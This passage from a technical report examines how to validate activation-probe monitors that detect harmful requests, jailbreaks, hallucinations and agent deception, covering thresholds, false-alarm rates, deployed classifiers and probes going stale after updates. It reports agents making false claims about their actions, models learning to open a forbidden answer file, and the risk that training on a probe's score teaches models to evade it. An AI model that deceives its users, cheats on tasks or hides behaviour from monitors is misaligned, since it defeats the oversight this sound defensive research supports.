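On AgentDojo, the probe's threshold for a 10% limit on false alarms was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, as the order-statistic rule requires. The probe then gave false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The distributions therefore probably differed, even though the benchmark and the agent were the same.

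A single false-alarm rate can also hide where the alarms occur. At the 5% limit, the text monitor gave two false alarms, a rate of 2.7%. Both were in tasks that involved the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%.

The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on what counts as a case. Gao allowed up to ten attempts per task, as in a system that retries, and counted an alarm on any safe attempt as a false alarm. When Gao repeated the analysis ten times with a single attempt per task and a new threshold each time, the combined monitor's TPR at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%. Some of this variation comes from the small number of positives, but an operator whose agent makes one attempt can't assume the ten-attempt result will apply.

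ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent negatives, fewer than the 29 needed to support a 10% limit on the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% confidence. Even with the threshold set at the highest calibration score, there would have been a 9% chance of the FPR exceeding that limit. The lowest limit that 23 negatives can support at the same confidence is about 12%. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitors raised no alarms. Gao did not count the resulting FPR of zero as a success, since a detector that never raises an alarm always has an FPR of zero. The test's 2,237 scored steps did not make up for the shortage of negatives, because steps from the same template are not independent.

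### Three levels of claim

Gao uses these results to separate three claims that papers about probes often run together:

- **Representation accessibility:** a probe can read the information from the activations. The evidence is a good ranking of new cases by a probe that was fixed beforehand.
- **Restricted predictive value:** the activations improve on a capable monitor that uses only what was visible at the same moment. The evidence is a gain over that monitor, with an interval that excludes zero and treats related rows as one case.
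- **Alarm-policy validity:** the detector works as an alarm. This takes a threshold locked on independent cases, an FPR within the limit on the test, an adequate TPR, and enough positive and negative test cases, all counted in the units on which the operator will act.

MUP and LASR reached restricted predictive value but could not go further, because Gao had not fixed the required number of test cases in advance and their true positive rates were below the study's 80% minimum. AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench reached only representation accessibility, because the combined monitor showed no clear gain over text.

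The 80% minimum was Gao's choice, and an operator with no other detector might accept less. Gao also didn't choose the four settings at random, so the study can't show how often alarm policies fail in general. The levels are still useful for composites because most of the evidence in earlier sections is about ranking, and an AUROC alone, however high, can establish only the first level.

### High AUROC, few detections

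A detector's performance at FPRs below 1% or 2% has almost no effect on its AUROC. A detector that caught nothing at FPRs below 2% and everything at higher FPRs would have an AUROC of 0.98, but an operator who could tolerate an FPR of only 1% would get no detections from it.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a real example that comes fairly close. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or sorting email, under pressures such as faulty tools or conflicting orders. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. To detect explicit false claims, the researchers trained a probe on the activations of a separate open model that read the transcripts, which is the fixed-observer design described earlier.

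On 37 transcripts with false claims and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Its detections depended very strongly on the threshold:

| FPR used to set the threshold | False-claim transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

With only 37 positives, the 95% intervals are roughly 9% to 34% for the first true positive rate and 41% to 71% for the second. The researchers also set the false positive rates per turn but counted detections per transcript, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% false positive rate per turn would give a false alarm in about 15% of honest transcripts.

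The actual FPR per transcript must be lower if the AUROC was calculated on whole transcripts, as the case counts suggest. At the 1% threshold, every honest transcript that triggers an alarm scores higher than all 30 false-claim transcripts that the probe missed. If more than 7 of the 295 honest transcripts triggered alarms, the AUROC would fall below 0.979. The FPR per transcript was therefore at most about 2.4% at this threshold and, by the same reasoning, at most about 4.7% at the 2% threshold.

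Zhang and colleagues also combined three probes, for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, into a detector that raises an alarm if any probe crosses its threshold. Its AUROC was 0.943, but at a 2% false-alarm rate it caught only 14 of 39 positives, whereas the false-claim probe alone caught 21 of 37. The combined target added only two positives, so most of the loss probably comes from the "any" rule. Three probes with a 2% false-alarm rate each could have a combined rate of up to 6%, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total at 2%. The developer therefore has to set the thresholds using the combined alarms.

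### How many alarms are correct

As the ten-case example near the start showed, few alarms are correct when positives are rare. With a base rate of $\pi$, the share that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

In Raghav's test, about 2% of the scored steps were leaks, and 24% of the flagged steps were actually leaks. If only 0.1% of steps were leaks, with the same true and false positive rates, about 1.5% of the flagged steps would be leaks.

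Suppose an operator handles 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 are harmful, and has a detector with the same error rates as Gao's combined monitor on LASR:

| Threshold for | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit | 72 of 100 | 2,428 | 2.9% |
| 10% limit | 78 of 100 | 9,121 | 0.8% |

The looser threshold catches 6 more harmful requests than the stricter one but adds almost 6,700 false alarms, or more than 1,000 for each extra detection. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewers would need about 208 hours a month for the stricter threshold and 767 for the looser one.

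For half of the alarms to be correct with a TPR of 72%, the FPR would have to be about 0.07%. The minimum-sample formula gives about 4,200 as the number of independent negatives needed to support that limit at 95% confidence. The TPR would drop at such a strict threshold, so the FPR would have to be even lower, which would require more negatives.

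## Deciding what the score may be used for and when to test again

The 2,428 monthly false alarms in the last example might be acceptable if each one takes five minutes of a reviewer's time, but not if each one cuts off a customer. Whether a detector is good enough depends on what happens when it raises an alarm, so the developer has to decide how the detector will be used before choosing the tests.

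### Four uses

Each row of this table adds to the tests in the rows above it:

| Use | Tests that the detector must have passed | Costliest error |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | label checks, shortcut controls, nested cross-validation | mistaking a shortcut for the property of interest |
| Ranking cases for human review | held-out domains, the model in use, a gain over text and metadata alone | a harmful case that ranks too low for anyone to read |
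| Automatic blocking | a locked threshold that keeps its false positive rate on real traffic, for each group of users | a false alarm, because it takes effect before anyone checks it |
| Supporting a claim that a model is safe | models known to have the dangerous behaviour, including some that acquired it in training | a miss, because people read silence as good news |

For a review queue, only the order of the scores matters, so poorly calibrated probabilities do little harm. The figure to report is the share of positives among the cases that reviewers have time to read. Reviewers never see the cases the detector misses, and checking for them is slow. In the last example, the stricter threshold leaves 28 harmful requests among 97,500 unflagged ones. A random check of 1,000 unflagged requests would miss all 28 about 75% of the time.

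Automatic blocking also requires evidence that blocking helps. Gao cites work in which interventions by a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could make AI agents less successful. Gao therefore evaluates the benefit of intervening separately from the quality of the alarms.

Safety claims are the hardest to support. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides some dangerous behaviour, and the detector finds nothing in 10,000 conversations. This would be almost conclusive if the detector's misses were independent, but a detector that can't detect the behaviour in this model will miss it every time. Five successes on five model families can't rule out a 45% chance that the detector has this flaw. If the chance is 45%, the evaluator's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 5%, and checking more conversations won't lower it further.

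### An invented validation plan

Here is a plan for an invented detector of hallucinations in answers based on a source document. An alarm holds the answer back until a reviewer has checked it, and the operator accepts false alarms on up to 10% of sound answers. The detector combines five signals:

- the share of attention on the document
- the average entropy of the output probabilities
- the lowest probability of any token in the answer
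- the amount by which the feed-forward networks change the next-token probabilities
- the similarity between activations early and late in the model

The same formula can run on any model because none of these signals is a probe. Every model processes the same 300 reference answers, and its mean and standard deviation for each signal are used to put the signals on one scale.

The four domains are news, customer support, medicine leaflets and insurance contracts. The five model families are A to E. The developer labels 4,000 answers, 200 for each combination of domain and family, and every answer uses a different document.

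| Purpose | Answers per combination | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Building the detector | 100 | 2,000 |
| Setting thresholds | 50 | 1,000 |
| Final test | 50 | 1,000 |

If a quarter of the answers contain hallucinations, each family has 150 sound answers for setting its threshold and another 150 for testing it. The work then proceeds in this order:

1. Before building anything, the developer writes down the use, the signals, every layer and pooling rule to try, the pass criteria and the consequences of each failure.
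2. Using only the building cases, the developer builds ten detectors. One uses all the domains and families, five leave out one family each, and four leave out one domain each. The developer then locks their signals, scaling and weights.
3. For the full detector, the developer sets one threshold per family. With 150 sound answers and a 10% limit, the order-statistic rule gives the ninth-highest score.
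4. The developer records a digital fingerprint of every file and scores the final test once.

The smallest of these builds uses 1,500 cases. With 20 candidate parameters and an expected $R^2$ of 0.2, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 800.

The pass criteria for the final test are:

- The full detector has an AUROC of at least 0.85. It beats both its best single signal and a classifier that uses text and metadata, and the 95% intervals for both gains exclude zero.
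- The AUROC is at least 0.75 on every left-out family and every left-out domain.
- In every family, the full detector flags at most 15 of the 150 sound answers.
- In every family, it flags at least 20 of the 50 hallucinated ones.

A good detector will sometimes fail strict criteria applied to several groups. Even if nothing changes between the threshold cases and the test cases, each family has about a 7% chance of exceeding 15 false alarms, and there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the five will. If a family fails only this criterion, the plan therefore allows one repeat test on 200 new answers, and the developer reports both results.

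Now suppose the AUROCs on the left-out families are 0.84, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.79 for A to D, but 0.61 for E. The developer can no longer claim that the detector works on new families, because one failure in five is compatible with failure on up to 66% of them. The developer can still use the full detector on A to D if it met the other criteria there, because those families have their own test results.

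To find out what went wrong with E, the developer refits the weights on E's 400 building cases, using cross-validation. If the AUROC rises to about 0.82, the signals work in E but need different weights. The developer then builds a separate detector for E, sets a new threshold, and tests it on new answers, having already seen the results on the old ones. If the AUROC stays near 0.61, these signals are not enough for E, and the detector stays off for that family. Either way, the developer still has to report E's failure along with the four passes.

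### What the validation report should contain

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, covers much of what a detector report needs, such as the source of the data, the definition of the outcome, the sample size, missing data and measures of performance. It was not designed for detectors that read another model's activations. Gao's "Operational Validity Contract" has eight fields that fill some of the gaps. For the invented plan, they would read:

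| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target: what the detector predicts | whether the answer contains a claim that the document doesn't support |
| Observability: what a monitor without internal access could see | the document, the question and the answer |
| Identity: what must not appear in two splits | the document |
| Timing: when the detector reads the signals | after the answer is complete, before the customer sees it |
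| Unit: what one alarm applies to | one answer |
| Comparator: the rival that the detector has to beat | a text and metadata classifier trained on the same cases |
| Calibration: how the developer set the threshold | ninth-highest of 150 sound answers in each family |
| Cost | five minutes of review per alarm; cost of the delay not measured |

The last entry follows Gao's practice of marking a cost as unmeasured instead of inferring it from the detector's accuracy. The report should also include:

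- every signal, layer and setting that the developer tried
- results for each domain and family, with the number of positives and negatives and an interval
- the exact model version, numerical precision and prompt template
- cases that are missing, and why
- anything that changed after the lock
- the changes that would require a new test

Gao's paper shows how to handle missing cases and late changes. Of 1,190 planned agent runs in the AgentDojo test, 25 did not finish, and Gao kept them in the record without running replacements. After the test, Gao also changed the alarm rule from "at or above the threshold" to "strictly above", and disclosed the change even though it altered none of the decisions.

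### Detectors in use

Google's published tests cover one kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks, and only the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues stated what each error costs. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They also used different kinds of prompts for choosing the threshold and for testing it. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge:

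| Test prompts | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long ordinary prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
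| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Neither probe was trained on long prompts. The linear probe averages its output over all tokens, so a short attack barely changes the average when there are hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which solves most of this problem. Its weighted error is close to Gemini's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it still misses more than four in ten of the attacks rewritten as stories. An operator who cares most about determined attackers should look at the miss rate on those attacks instead of the weighted error.

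Kramár and colleagues also tried using the probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini. This combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide.

Anthropic's system is a composite in regular use conditions. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain, a linear probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a language model trained as a classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares it with three earlier systems that only read text:

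| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 |

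The 0.050% figure comes from a shadow deployment in which the system scored real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This is far better evidence about false alarms than a test on curated prompts, but it doesn't measure misses. Cunningham and colleagues tested for those with about 1,700 hours of paid attempts to break the system, and nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

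The new system uses less compute than the earlier ones, but it isn't clear that it is more robust. With one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems. The payment scheme and the questions also changed between systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, so a programme that finds none doesn't rule them out. On another set of tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so its false alarms may fall mainly on scientists.

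The interpretability company Goodfire built a detector of personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten. According to the podcast Latent Space, it works token by token in English and Japanese, and Goodfire could not train it on real customers' data. Its development data is therefore synthetic, and all real traffic is a new domain for it. Goodfire's monitor on the model-hosting platform Baseten reportedly catches 94% of bad sessions and flags 8.7% of safe ones. If 1% of sessions were bad, about 10% of its alarms would be correct. That rate could be acceptable for a review queue but not for automatic blocking, and an operator would first need to know how many sessions the test used and where they came from.

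### How monitors go stale

Operators often update a model without changing its detector. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that the model should refuse. It then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the updated versions.

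| Update | Tests | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 1,440 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, on a model at lower precision (QLoRA) | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning clearly does more damage than lower precision, but the percentages are less certain than they look because the 1,680 fine-tuning tests cover only eight fine-tuned models. The tests combine those models with four monitors, six layers and five versions of each probe, and half of the LoRA tests are repeats with the added weights merged into the model. Different fine-tuning data could give quite different rates.

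The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal data but only 8% for refusal, even though some of the fine-tuning was about refusal. A developer therefore can't tell from the subject of an update whether a probe still works.

AUROC again understates the loss at strict thresholds. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the median TPR at a 1% FPR fell by 12 percentage points. TPR at a 1% FPR is calculated with a new threshold after every update, so Duan's results don't measure how many false alarms the old threshold would raise. Shire and Kim's model updates and Rathmayr and colleagues' accidental change of precision both did damage, so even a change of precision that looks harmless calls for checking the threshold.

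Many stale probes can be repaired without labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the converted activations. Of 216 tests, 111 had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111. That is a lenient standard for a repair, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. For personal data, the repaired probes had AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The developer has to keep the old model to fit the map, and still has to check the threshold.

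Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would go stale, using only information available before the update. It ranked the probes better than simple averages from past updates did, even for a type of update that wasn't in its training data, but the advantage was small for a base model that wasn't. The ranking can help a developer decide which probes to check first, but the developer still has to check them.

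### Changes that require a new test

| Change | Smallest adequate response |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | run stored cases through the locked detector and check the false alarms and detections |
| Prompt template or system prompt | the same, then reset the threshold if the scores have moved |
| Fine-tuning, even with few added weights | label new cases from the updated model, reset the threshold and repeat the final test |
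| New model version | treat it as a new model, and refit any probe |
| New users, tasks or languages | label a sample of the new traffic and report each group separately |
| New signals, weights or reference examples | treat it as a new detector and repeat the whole validation |
| Training the model on the detector's score | measure the behaviour without the detector, then refit |

A check with stored cases takes little compute, so the operator can run it after every change. Suppose the detector has an FPR of 1%, and the operator keeps 300 harmless cases and investigates if more than 7 of them trigger an alarm. If nothing has changed, the check will lead to an investigation about 1% of the time. If the FPR has risen to 5%, it will do so about 98% of the time. The stored set needs harmful cases too, because if an update lowered every score, the harmless cases would trigger no alarms and the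 detector would appear to be working normally.

Stored cases can be reused to test detectors that read users' prompts or finished text. If the detector reads signals while the model writes its own answers, an updated model will write different answers, so the old labels no longer apply and the operator has to collect and label new ones.

### Training on the detector's score

In November 2026, Goodfire presented a method that uses a probe's signals to train the model itself. Booth describes the main test in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. When training rewarded only correct solutions, they learned to open the file almost every time, but when it also penalised them whenever the probe detected cheating, they almost never did. On chess problems afterwards, the model trained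 without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the model trained with it.

These promising results come from models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. Researchers don't need the probe to see whether a model opened a file, so the evidence that cheating fell doesn't have to depend on the probe's score.

Many behaviours leave no such trace, so a falling score is ambiguous. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and a detector flags 90 of them. After the model is trained on the score, the detector flags only one. The model may have stopped cheating on nearly every task, or it may still cheat on all 100 in a way the detector no longer recognises. Because the score falls in both cases, some researchers regard training on internal signals as taboo, Booth reports. Thomas Fel, a co-author of the Goodfire paper, replies that recalibrating the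 probe could make a displaced pattern detectable again in their experiments, and that more sophisticated methods may find it where recalibration fails.

A developer who trains on a score therefore needs labels that don't depend on it, such as logs of what the model did or a human investigation of a random sample. With those labels, the developer can compare the frozen detector with a refitted one. If the refitted detector finds cases that the frozen one misses, the behaviour persists but its internal signs have changed. In a composite, training pushes hardest on the signals with the largest weights, so the developer should check each signal separately.

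Keeping a second detector out of training is useful, but both detectors may rely on the same features of the activations and fail together. Developers also indirectly select for models that score well on a detector when they pick the training run with the fewest alarms or remove training examples that the detector flags, though less strongly than when they put the score in the reward.
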